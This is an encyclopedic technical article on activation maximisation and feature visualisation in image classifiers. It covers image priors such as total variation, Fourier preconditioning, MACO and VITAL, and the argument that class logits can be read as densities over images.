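# Activation maximisation in image classifiers: does it show the decision rule or a learned density of images?

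## What is activation maximisation, and what is in dispute?

Activation maximisation, also called activity maximisation, is a method for studying trained neural networks. It searches for an input, usually an image, that makes one chosen value in the network as high as possible, such as the activation of a single internal unit or the score for the class "banana". The network stays fixed and only the image changes. The resulting image is called a feature visualisation, a term that also covers the wider practice of interpreting networks with such images. Many researchers read the images as pictures of what a network has learned to detect. Others think they show something else, or very little, for reasons that depend on how an image classifier gets from pixels to an answer.

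### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528. These numbers pass through a stack of layers made up of simple computing elements called units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result, which is called its activation. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The grid of activations from one such set is called a channel. Training adjusts the weights on a large collection of labelled images until the outputs match the labels. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), gives the usual description of the trained network, in which early layers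 respond to edges and corners, intermediate layers to components such as a door or a leaf, and the last few layers to whole buildings or trees.

The final layer has one unit for each class. Its raw output for class i, written f_i(x) for an image x, is the logit of that class, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(y = i | x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

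The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Take a classifier with only three classes and give it three different images:

| Image | Logits: cat, dog, fox | Probabilities: cat, dog, fox |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| C | 2, −3, −4 | 99.1%, 0.7%, 0.2% |

The cat logit is five points higher for image B than for image A, but the probabilities are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Image C has the same cat logit as image A but a far higher cat probability, because its other two logits are lower. Anyone searching for the ideal "cat" image therefore has to decide whether to maximise the logit or the probability.

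The search uses the input-gradient, the derivative of a chosen output with respect to the pixels. It has one entry per input number (150,528 in the example above), and each entry gives the rate at which the output would rise if that number increased slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the derivatives used to change the weights during training, can also compute the whole input-gradient in one backward pass. Activation maximisation uses this gradient to change the image.

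### Models of labels and models of images

A classifier's decision rule consists of the probabilities p(y|x) and the label that follows from them. A model of p(y|x), called a discriminative model, gives the probability of each label y for a given image x, but not how plausible x is as an image. Television static still gets probabilities that add up to one, and they can strongly favour one label. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) reproduces an image of high-frequency noise that no person would recognise as anything, but that is labelled "bell pepper" by a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs.

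A generative model describes the images themselves with a density, a function p(x) that gives every possible image a value of zero or more and totals one over all possible images. The density is high where images are common, so a good density for photographs should be far higher for a snapshot of a street than for static. The class-conditional density, p(x|y), describes the images within one class. The two kinds of model combine to give the joint distribution of images and labels, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x). Knowing p(y|x) does not determine p(x), because two models can agree on the label probabilities of every image and disagree completely about which images are likely.

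Some networks learn both a decision rule and a density of images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) deals with joint energy-based models, in which a single set of logits defines both. An ordinary classifier's training objective rewards high probability for the correct label and contains no term for the likelihood of the image.

### The method and its neighbours

The name and the first formula come from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. If h(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, they look for

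x* = arg max h(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

The condition fixes the overall size of the input at some value ρ. Without it, a search could often raise the activation indefinitely just by increasing the contrast. For a unit in the first layer, whose input is a weighted sum of pixels, the maximising image is the unit's own pattern of weights. Deeper units have no such direct solution, so Erhan and his co-authors start from random pixels, compute the input-gradient, move the image a small step in that direction and repeat until the activation stops rising. On large classifiers, this search alone tends to produce noise, so practitioners add an image prior, meaning a preference for natural-looking images.

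Feature visualisations are easy to confuse with saliency maps. A saliency map marks the pixels in a particular photograph that most affect a given output, typically by the size of the input-gradient at each pixel. A feature visualisation represents a unit or class and is not tied to any photograph. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines *interpreting* a class as finding a prototype for it, and *explaining* a decision as finding the features of one example that contributed to it. Both tasks can use the same gradient, so an argument about what input-gradients mean tends to apply to both.

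The other related method is to run a whole dataset through the network and keep the images that activate the unit most. These images are real, which is a large advantage, and the search can also find images that activate the unit moderately. But Erhan and colleagues noted that it is unclear how many images to keep, or how to work out what they have in common. Nguyen and colleagues add that the dataset may lack the informative images, and that a photograph leaves it unclear what caused the activation. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit strongly, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch.

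### A short history

The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain angles and positions. Neuroscientists call such an image a preferred stimulus. In an artificial network, researchers can compute the stimulus instead of testing candidate images.

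The 2009 report applied activation maximisation to small networks that had learned without labels, on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images only 12 pixels wide. For a given unit, nine random starting points mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised Erhan and his co-authors. One of their networks was generative and could produce images with a given unit switched on, so they also compared the method with sampling. The samples, or their average, could look like training examples, while activation maximisation gave something more like parts of images. They thought the parts might be the more accurate account of the unit. The relation between a maximising image and a density over images was therefore already under discussion in 2009.

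Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a classifier with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. They maximised the logit rather than the softmax probability because a search can raise the probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, as image C illustrates. They also tried maximising the probability, but the pictures were worse. The same paper introduced gradient saliency maps.

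Activation maximisation gained public attention in June 2015 with Google's post on "Inceptionism". Mordvintsev and colleagues began with noise and nudged it towards "banana", which worked once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. They concluded that networks trained to discriminate between images hold "quite a bit of the information needed to generate images too", which bears directly on the later argument. They also altered photographs to amplify whatever a whole layer already responded to, which filled clouds with animals. Two weeks later they released the code (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *DeepDream*), and the pictures spread well beyond the research world.

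Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, turned a collection of tricks into something like a standard method and published images for every channel of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also called Inception-V1. The method remains in use. For example, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) maximises class logits to picture tissue types in computational pathology. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activations using components meant to be easier to interpret.

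### What the parties disagree about

The standard argument for the favourable reading comes from the 2017 article, in which Olah and colleagues say that optimisation helps to show "what a model is really looking for" because it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. A photograph includes whatever else was in the frame, whereas a search that starts from noise should add little that does not raise the activation. The best-known illustration is older. When the Google team maximised "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, and the team inferred that the training images had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Olah and colleagues expect that feature visualisation alone will never give a fully satisfactory understanding, and they show units whose images mix unrelated things, such as one that responds to two kinds of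 animal face and also to car bodies. In a recent essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata blames much of this apparent mixing on the architecture of the early networks and on weak interpretability tools, and reports that nearly all the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret once the architecture improves.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, agree that gradients and the images made from them carry information, but dispute what that information is about. They start from images A and B, which have the same probabilities. Adding the same function of the image to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, but it can radically change each logit's gradient and the image that maximises the logit, so the decision rule does not determine the image. They propose treating each logit as the logarithm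 of a density, up to a constant. The input-gradient is then the density's score, which *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) defines as the gradient of its logarithm, and climbing it leads to a mode, a point where the density is highest. On this account, the "banana" picture shows the peak of a density of banana images implicit in the network, and its use for interpreting the classifier as a classifier "may be limited". It is unclear why the pictures often resemble their class, since ordinary training does not optimise for such a density. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that training unintentionally brings the implicit density close to the real one, but they leave open why.

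Their argument is strongest for class logits. Olah and colleagues made most of their images from channels inside the network, which do not feed directly into a softmax. Adding the same function to every channel in a hidden layer would generally change the network's output. A defender of feature visualisation could therefore fully accept the density reading for class images and still hold that images made from hidden channels show what they appear to show.

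That defence does not answer Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), whose objection in *Don't trust your eyes* does not concern softmax. They reason that if the image for "cat" explains how a network handles cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In the network they tested, it mostly did not until the later layers. They also point out that knowing where a function peaks reveals almost nothing about its values elsewhere, unless one already knows a good deal about the function. They recommend the method for exploration but advise against using it to confirm a hypothesis.

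A related worry applies even if the density reading is right and the density is a good one. In many dimensions, a mode can look unlike any ordinary sample. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but that sequence is almost certain never to occur. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this mismatch part of their case against activation maximisation, which they class as mode-seeking and prone to images unlike natural ones. They prefer to sample from the distribution of natural images, reweighted towards those that activate the feature. The density in their method comes from a separately trained image generator, so a striking detail in the picture may come from the network under study, the generator, or both. Nguyen and colleagues had already noted this difficulty for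 powerful priors in general.

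## How is an activation-maximising image made?

The core loop of activation maximisation fits into a dozen lines of code. Most of the effort goes into the image prior, which is the set of penalties, random transformations and other techniques that make the pictures recognisable. The analyst chooses each one, and each affects the result.

### The basic loop

The analyst first picks a score s(x), a single number that the network computes from the image x. *Feature Visualization* covers the usual options:

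| Target | Score s(x) |
|---|---|
| Neuron | The activation of one unit at one position in the image |
| Channel | The activations of one channel, added up over all positions |
| Direction | A weighted combination of channels, for example "black and white" plus "mosaic" |
| Layer | The squares of all activations in a layer, added up (the DeepDream score) |
| Class | The logit or, less often, the softmax probability |

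Analysts can also define scores for a particular purpose. For example, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) adds up the activations of several neurons that contributed to one prediction and makes a single image for all of them.

A channel's score includes its activation at every position, so each extra copy of a pattern raises the score, and images made by maximising a channel often repeat the same pattern. Many convolutional classifiers average their last layer over all positions before computing the logits, so maximising a logit also rewards copies.

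The rest is repetition:

```
choose a score s, a penalty R, a strength λ, a step size η
x ← random noise
repeat N times:
    τ ← a small random shift, rotation or rescaling
    g ← gradient of [ s(τ(x)) − λ R(x) ] with respect to x
    x ← x + η g
return x
```

The original 2009 method limited the overall size of the input and did not use τ or R. The loop ends after a fixed number of steps (between 256 and 2,560 in the recipes below) or once the activation passes a threshold. The loop climbs to a local peak, which may not be the highest one.

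Without the random transformation, the loop looks for

x* = arg max [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

R(x) is large for images that are unnatural by some chosen measure, and λ sets how much activation the analyst will give up to make the image more natural. The image depends only on the network when λ = 0, and hardly depends on it when λ is very large.

Zhou and colleagues point out that x* is also the peak of a density proportional to exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor is the image prior, written as a density. They conclude that the picture mixes what the unit responds to with the kinds of images that R penalises least. A penalty on roughness, for example, gives smooth pictures even for a unit that responds to rough textures.

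### Why plain ascent gives noise

Part of the explanation is that a typical image contains 150,528 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. Suppose the entries of the gradient average 0.001 in size. If every number, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 1.5. That direction can differ from one pixel to the next, so many such steps together look like static.

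The network's structure adds its own checkerboard pattern to the image. Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through their layers, often by moving a filter two pixels at a time. A filter three pixels wide then covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, and 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 fall under two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall under only one. Backpropagation adds up the contributions from all windows, so every other pixel tends to receive a larger gradient, which produces the checkerboard in two dimensions. *Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of the noise to such layers and to pooling, another way of shrinking the grid, but says the causes are not fully understood.

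The same loop can start from a photograph. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) started from a photograph of a ladybird and ran 30 steps on ResNet50V2, a convolutional classifier, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.01 in total. The network then classified the image as a monarch butterfly, though it still looked like a ladybird to a person. Such images are called adversarial examples. A vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, needed a limit of 0.05, and the changes formed a visible grid, possibly because of the patches. The demonstration covers only three photographs, but it fits the explanation above.

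The noise therefore shows patterns that the network really does respond to strongly. Practitioners suppress it because these patterns rarely occur in photographs and people can't interpret them.

### Penalties, blurring and random transformations

The simplest penalty is the L2 penalty, which sums the squared pixel values, measured from mid-grey. Its gradient is proportional to the pixel value, so each step pulls every pixel towards grey. This prevents extreme colours but does not smooth the image.

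Total variation targets roughness directly by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(x) = Σ |x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j}|

A row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 1, 1 and a row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 both have a sum of squares of 2. The total variation is 1 for the first row, which contains a single edge, and 3 for the second, which has fine stripes. A search that penalises total variation will therefore produce stripes only where they raise the score considerably.

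Blurring has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. Nguyen and colleagues write the step as

x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + η g

where r is an operation that makes the image slightly blurrier. This form also allows operations that have no usable gradient. The drawback of both remedies is that edges, fur and other legitimate detail disappear along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which blurs within regions but mostly leaves edges alone, helps a little.

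Random transformations work differently. If the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image before each gradient step, the loop maximises the average score over all those versions:

x* = arg max E_τ[ s(τ(x)) ]

At each of 2,560 steps, the recipe in *Feature Visualization* pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 and crops the padding. A checkerboard that raises the score only when it lines up with the network's grid stops working after a shift of one pixel, while a banana remains recognisable. This is appropriate only if small shifts should not matter to the unit. The picture will be misleading for a unit that does depend on the exact position of fine detail.

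### Searching in Fourier space

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, some coarse and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). In photographs, coarse waves carry most of the energy. Instead of changing pixels, the program can change a list z of wave coefficients and convert it back:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, and ⊙ multiplies each coefficient by its weight in w, which is larger for coarse (low-frequency) waves. Under plain gradient ascent the weight acts twice, once in the gradient and once in the conversion back to pixels. If w is inversely proportional to frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency grows a hundred times more slowly, given the same gradient with respect to its amplitude in the image. *Feature Visualization* applies a similar change of coordinates to colour. Red, green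 and blue rise and fall together in photographs, so the paper measures their correlation in the training set and searches in colour coordinates that remove it.

The change of coordinates, which engineers call preconditioning, alters only the path the search takes. In principle, the search can still reach any image, and the same images give the highest activation. Whether the different path alone explains the better pictures is an open question. The article reports that ordinary ascent keeps improving over exponentially more steps, as if it were only slower. But the change of coordinates reduces fine noise even when no other remedy is used, so it seems to affect which local maximum the search reaches.

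The weights matter more than the Fourier transform itself. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the frequency domain with suppressing noise, but their pseudo-code has no weights and takes plain gradient steps. Without weights, a Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates (apart from an overall scale), and plain gradient ascent takes the same path in rotated coordinates as in the original ones. Unless their program does something that the pseudo-code omits, the random transformations are probably what suppresses the noise. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) uses the pictures to get an idea of a hidden class inside a classifier. Its method does include weights, and the analyst again chooses the one setting that controls how steeply they fall.

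### MACO: fix the magnitudes, search the phases

The 2017 recipe worked well on GoogLeNet but poorly on many later networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, then averaged the images' Fourier magnitudes (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, 2023). The images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and suspect that the weights w no longer suppress the fine waves in very deep models.

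Their method, MACO, replaces the weights with a fixed constraint. It writes each coefficient as r·e^{iφ}, with magnitude r and phase φ, sets every r to its average over ImageNet photographs, and searches only over the phases:

φ* = arg max E_τ[ s(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ]

The search starts from random phases and takes 256 steps. It uses two random transformations instead of about ten: a little added noise and a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. There is no λ to tune. The justification comes from experiments on human vision, in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

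MACO's constraint gives images of a zebra and a clear sky the same magnitudes, although photographs of the two have very different ones. It also fixes the total contrast, so the search can rearrange the initial noise but cannot fade it out. Fel and colleagues hide irrelevant areas with a transparency map. They add up the size of the gradient at each pixel during the search, then hide the areas where the total stayed small.

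One study compared recipes without human judges by computing three scores on 500 class images from each of three networks. The plausibility score measures how far an image is from real photographs of its class, based on activations inside the network. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of photographs, using the features of a separate network. Lower is better for both scores. The transferability score is the share of images that another classifier labels correctly.

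MACO scored better than the 2017 recipe on all three measures. For FlexiViT, a vision transformer, plausibility was 1,473 against 1,815 and FID was 231 against 250, where lower is better for both. On transferability, six other classifiers labelled MACO's images correctly more often in all 18 comparisons, by 11 to 70 percentage points. MACO's advantage on the first two measures comes partly from its design, which gives its images the magnitudes of an average photograph. Transferability is better evidence, although a natural spectrum may help there too.

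Fel and colleagues also removed the parts of MACO one after another:

| Recipe, on FlexiViT | Logit reached | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| Without the transparency map | 5.05 | 208.1 |
| Also without random crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| Also without added noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
| 2017 Fourier recipe | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| 2017 recipe without random transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

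The images with the highest logits are the furthest from photographs. The complete version of MACO produces images much closer to photographs, as measured by FID, than the stripped-down version does, but they reach less than half the logit. A published "maximising" image is therefore usually far from the maximum, and how far depends on the method. Fel and colleagues also caution that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network. If a network relies on some unnatural cue, an informative image may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, and MACO does not allow this.

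### VITAL: match the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) records how each channel responds to a set of reference photographs, then searches for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations rather than one that maximises an activation. For a class, the references are 50 random training photographs of that class. For an inner unit, they are the 50 image patches, each from a different photograph, that activate it most.

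The comparison works by rank. Suppose a channel has four positions, with activations 5, 1, 4 and 0 in the current image. In the reference photographs the sorted activations average 0, 0, 1 and 6, which means one strong response and little else. VITAL pairs the values in order of size, so 5 gets the target 6, 4 gets the target 1, and the other two get 0. The loss is the mean squared difference, (1 + 1 + 9 + 0) / 4 = 2.75. Most of it comes from the second strong response, so the next steps will mainly weaken that extra copy. This is how the method avoids tiling. The full loss, which the search makes as small as possible, is

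L(x) = Σ_layers MSE(activations of x, matched reference activations) + α₁ TV(x) + α₂ ‖x‖₂

Nothing in it rewards a high activation, so VITAL is strictly speaking a replacement for activation maximisation and not a version of it.

For inner units, Görgün and colleagues also multiply each activation by its relevance to the chosen unit. Without this weighting, the image for a unit that responds to a bird's beak would reproduce grass, because many of the unit's references contain it. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a unit's output among the earlier activations that contributed to it.

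Their evaluation asks whether the network itself gives the image the intended label, and whether CLIP does. CLIP is a separate model that matches images with text descriptions. The results for ResNet50 include DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses statistics of the network's features:

| Images | Correct label from ResNet50 | Correct label from CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
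| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| 2017 Fourier recipe | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |

On ViT-L-32, a large vision transformer, CLIP recognised 56% of VITAL's images and 18% of MACO's.

The figures for MACO are hard to reconcile with those in its own paper. Here ResNet50 mislabels most of the images made to maximise its own logits, whereas in the MACO paper other classifiers correctly labelled between 82% and 97% of the ResNetV2 images. The networks, image sizes and optimisers differ, and such details evidently matter, since MACO's figure drops from 29.4% at 224 pixels to 2.1% at 1,024. The comparison with the 2017 recipe is also not quite fair, because Görgün and colleagues ran that recipe with MACO's settings instead of the recipe's own list of transformations.

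For inner units, researchers measured how often a generated picture activates the unit more strongly than a photograph does, using the 50 photographs that activate it most. A score of 0.5 means a tie. Averaged over 90 units, VITAL scored 0.56, the 2017 recipe 0.31 and MACO 0.26. So the 2017 recipe and MACO, which both try to maximise an activation, usually fell short of the best photographs, at least with these settings.

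VITAL scores well because its images are based partly on photographs of the class. Görgün and colleagues tested the effect of these references by mixing in photographs of other classes. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's accuracy on the generated images fell from 66.6% to 47.3%, but ResNet50 still gave 99.9% of them the intended label. The choice of photographs therefore limits how an image looks far more than the need to get the intended label from the network.

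VITAL's standard class images leave out relevance weighting. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the standard image includes parts such as the stem. Adding the weighting leaves only the cap and the colour of the spores, which according to Görgün and colleagues is what the classifier uses. They describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness. The method fails entirely for some classes, including "scorpion" and "water snake" on ViT-L-32.

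### Vision transformers and self-supervised models

A vision transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense. The common ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches and represents each patch by 768 numbers at every layer. Attention layers exchange information between patches. Feed-forward layers then process each patch separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 and then reducing them back to 768.

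Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, treat entry i of every patch as one feature and maximise its sum over all patches. They use a small total-variation penalty, shifts of up to 32 pixels, random changes of colour and brightness, and random noise that fades to zero over 400 steps. They average each step over eight randomly altered copies of the image.

The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Features from the expanded part of the feed-forward layer gave readable pictures, with edges and textures in early layers and whole objects in late ones. The same method gave mostly high-frequency patterns for the keys, queries and values of the attention layers. Keys and queries determine how much each patch draws on the others, and values carry the content that passes between them. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the 768 numbers in the keys,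 queries and values have to represent many concepts at once, while the 3,072 in the expanded feed-forward layer leave room to separate them. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They ran the method on 38 transformer models and printed each picture next to the photographs that most activate the feature, so readers can compare them.

Zhu and Cangelosi also add up one entry over all patches, but they take it from the 768 numbers that pass between layers. Their pictures for ViT-B/16 are more abstract and diffuse than those for three convolutional networks, and they attribute this to attention and perhaps to the model's size. The finding of Ghiasi and colleagues suggests a simpler cause for the inner layers, that the 768 numbers are a poor target for maximisation. This cannot fully explain the difference, because the pictures for the class logits were diffuse too. Nobody can separate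 the effects of attention and size from this comparison, because the only transformer among the four networks is also by far the largest.

Self-supervised models learn from images without labels, so they have no class logits to maximise. One substitute is feature inversion, in which the analyst runs a photograph through the network and searches for a new image with the same internal representation. *Hypersolid* (2026) starts this search at 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges the canvas in stages to 224 by 224. The search minimises the cosine distance (the difference in direction) between the two representations, plus a total-variation penalty, and shifts the image randomly by up to 32 pixels.

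*Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026) uses DINOv3, a self-supervised transformer that summarises an image in 384 numbers. Its training pushed different crops and recolourings of an image towards similar summaries. Jensen applies the same kinds of crops and recolourings during the search, which suppresses noise. They are better justified than most hand-picked transformations because the model's training defines which changes should not matter. He also trained a sparse autoencoder to find about 12,000 directions in the space of these 384 numbers, and generated an image for each, including one of corn kernels and one of a triumphal arch.

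Models can also share a target. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one set of concepts jointly on a supervised transformer and two models trained without class labels, so that concept number k refers to the same thing in all three. It then uses MACO to maximise the concept in each model separately. Because the method stays the same, differences between the three images are more likely to come from the models, although the method can still suit one network better than another. Zhou and colleagues applied MACO to features of a convolutional DINOv3 model, tuning it so that the images activated the features about as strongly as the best photographs did, and often still saw high-frequency artefacts.

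### Units that respond to several things

Searches from different random starting points usually produce similar pictures, as Erhan and colleagues found. This happens even when a unit responds to quite different things, such as the unit Nguyen and colleagues mention that detects both human and lion faces. One way to get more varied pictures is to sort the training photographs into clusters and start a separate search from the average image of each cluster. Another is to maximise two units together. For example, maximising "bird" with "apron" produces a different bird from maximising "bird" with "candles".

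*Feature Visualization* makes several images at once and adds a term that rewards differences between them. For each image the program computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, whose entry G_ij multiplies the activations of channels i and j at each position and adds up the products. It records which textures occur together, but not where. The diversity term is

C = − Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} cos(G_a, G_b)

where a and b run over the images and cos is the cosine similarity of their tables. The search maximises C along with the activations.

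Unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet illustrates the effect. The picture made without the diversity term shows two eyes under downward curves, and a reader would probably conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some pictures have no eyes and one has upward curves, but all of them show fur. The photographs that activate the unit are consistent with this, and include a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

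The diversity term can also make the images misleading. The article reports that pushing the images to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and that the images for a unit that responds to balls blended several kinds of ball instead of showing clean examples. There is also no principled way to decide how different the images should be.

For such units, VITAL sorts the reference patches into groups and makes one picture per group. In ResNet50, it splits one channel into "burrito" and "dog body", and another into "mattress" and "race car". The groups come from the photographs, so they cannot reveal anything the dataset lacks.

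### One class under different settings

Nguyen and colleagues compared images made to maximise the "bell pepper" logit of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, without a prior and with seven published methods. Without a prior, the result is the noise described earlier. Penalising extreme pixel values or total variation, blurring the image, or favouring realistic colour statistics in small patches produces shiny green fragments of pepper all over the image. Keeping the changes near the centre and starting from an average of real photographs instead of noise make the image somewhat more coherent.

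Taken alone, the scattered fragments could suggest that the network has learned the skin of a pepper but not its shape. Nguyen and colleagues raise that possibility, but they also suggest that a search that changes pixels one by one can add another patch of green skin far more easily than it can arrange a whole pepper. The images cannot show which explanation is right, because the number of peppers in them changes with the method used to make them, while the network stays the same.

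Recent comparisons on newer models have the same problem. Jensen inverted the summary of one alpine photograph with raw pixels, with raw pixels and random crops, and with an untrained network that draws the image. The untrained network's image clearly shows mountains, snow and a lake, but its colours and contrast are stronger than the photograph's, and some objects are duplicated or out of place. He suspects that much of this distortion comes from his procedure and asks readers to discount it. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) similarly compares pixels, an untrained network and a trained diffusion model for a croissant, a dalmatian, an orange and a sailboat. Its targets include features predicted from recordings of a person's brain activity. The choice of prior matters even more for these targets, because a polished picture can hide a poor prediction.

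## How can a classifier's logits be read as a density over images?

Most methods for generating class images maximise a logit, though the image prior also affects the result. Srinivas and Fleuret interpret that logit as a log-density. The derivation takes a few lines of algebra and requires no change to the network.

### From softmax to a joint density

Take any classifier with logits f_y(x), one for each class y, and define a joint distribution of images and labels:

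p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) dx

This resembles softmax, but the total Z covers every possible image as well as every label. Adding up over the labels gives the density of images regardless of class:

p(x) = Σ_y exp(f_y(x)) / Z

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label for a given image:

p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Z cancels and leaves the usual softmax, so the joint model gives every image the same label probabilities as the original classifier. To get the density of images within one class, divide p(x, y) by the overall share of that class, p(y) = Z_y / Z, where Z_y = ∫ exp(f_y(x)) dx:

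p(x|y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z_y

log p(x|y) = f_y(x) − log Z_y

Z_y is the same for every image, so it drops out of the gradient with respect to the pixels:

∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ f_y(x)

The left side is the score function of the class density, and the right side is the input-gradient of the logit. Srinivas and Fleuret assume for simplicity that all classes are equally likely, but the identity holds without that assumption. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the score doesn't depend on the normalising constant, which is usually impossible to compute. The score still determines the whole density, because integrating it along a path between two images gives the difference in their log-densities.

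The cat, dog and fox example from the start shows how the density differs from the probabilities:

| Image | Logits: cat, dog, fox | Cat probability | Density among cats (A = 1) | Density among all images (A = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 7, 6, 5 | 66.5% | 148 | 148 |
| C | 2, −3, −4 | 99.1% | 1 | 0.67 |

Each of B's logits is five higher than A's, so B's density is e⁵ ≈ 148 times A's. A and C have the same density among cat images, although the classifier assigns C a much higher probability of being a cat.

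Ratios like these don't require Z. Srinivas and Fleuret use this to reinterpret a common test of saliency maps, which deletes the pixels that a map marks as unimportant and measures how much the logit changes. That change is the log of the density ratio between the altered image and the original, so they recommend measuring the change in class probability or accuracy instead.

### Earlier versions of the idea

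Bridle (1990), in *Probabilistic Interpretation of Feedforward Classification Network Outputs*, proposed softmax as the last stage of a classifying network. He showed that if each unit feeding the softmax computes the squared distance from the input to a centre, the outputs are the correct class probabilities for classes with Gaussian (bell-shaped) densities. Later work started from softmax classifiers and derived densities from them.

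Dai, Lu and Wu (2014), in *Generative Modeling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from a trained classifier and wrote the class density as

p(x|y) = exp(f_y(x)) q(x) / Z_y

where q is a reference density shared by all classes, such as Gaussian noise. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, dropped q and stated the version derived above. "Energy" is the negative of an unnormalised log-density, so the energy of an image with a label is simply minus the logit. They then trained networks to make this density fit real images.

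Leaving out q means choosing a uniform reference. Dai and colleagues noted that many different choices of q are compatible with the class probabilities. Reading the logits as a density therefore involves an assumption that the classifier's predictions cannot confirm.

### When the density exists

The construction gives a probability distribution only if Z is finite, which is guaranteed when pixel values stay within a fixed range. The logits of an ordinary network are continuous, so on a closed and bounded box none of them exceeds some maximum M, and Z is at most e^M times the number of classes times the volume of the box. For digital images the integral becomes a finite sum, because each of the 150,528 numbers takes one of 256 values. That sum covers roughly 10^362,507 images, far too many for anyone to compute it.

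If pixel values can be arbitrarily large, Z may be infinite. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, r), which makes every logit piecewise linear. If some logit rises or stays level as the image moves away from the origin across a range of directions, Z is infinite. For example, with a single pixel and f(x) = x, the area under eˣ is infinite. Multiplying by a standard Gaussian makes the area finite, because exp(x − x²/2) is a bell curve centred on 1.

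Xie, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Generative ConvNet*, use a Gaussian reference in this way and note that their density would not be integrable without it. The logarithm of the Gaussian factor is −‖x‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant, which is the L2 penalty with λ = 1/(2σ²). The penalty therefore also makes the density integrable.

It has another consequence. At a smooth peak the total gradient is zero, so

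∇ f_y(x) = x / σ²

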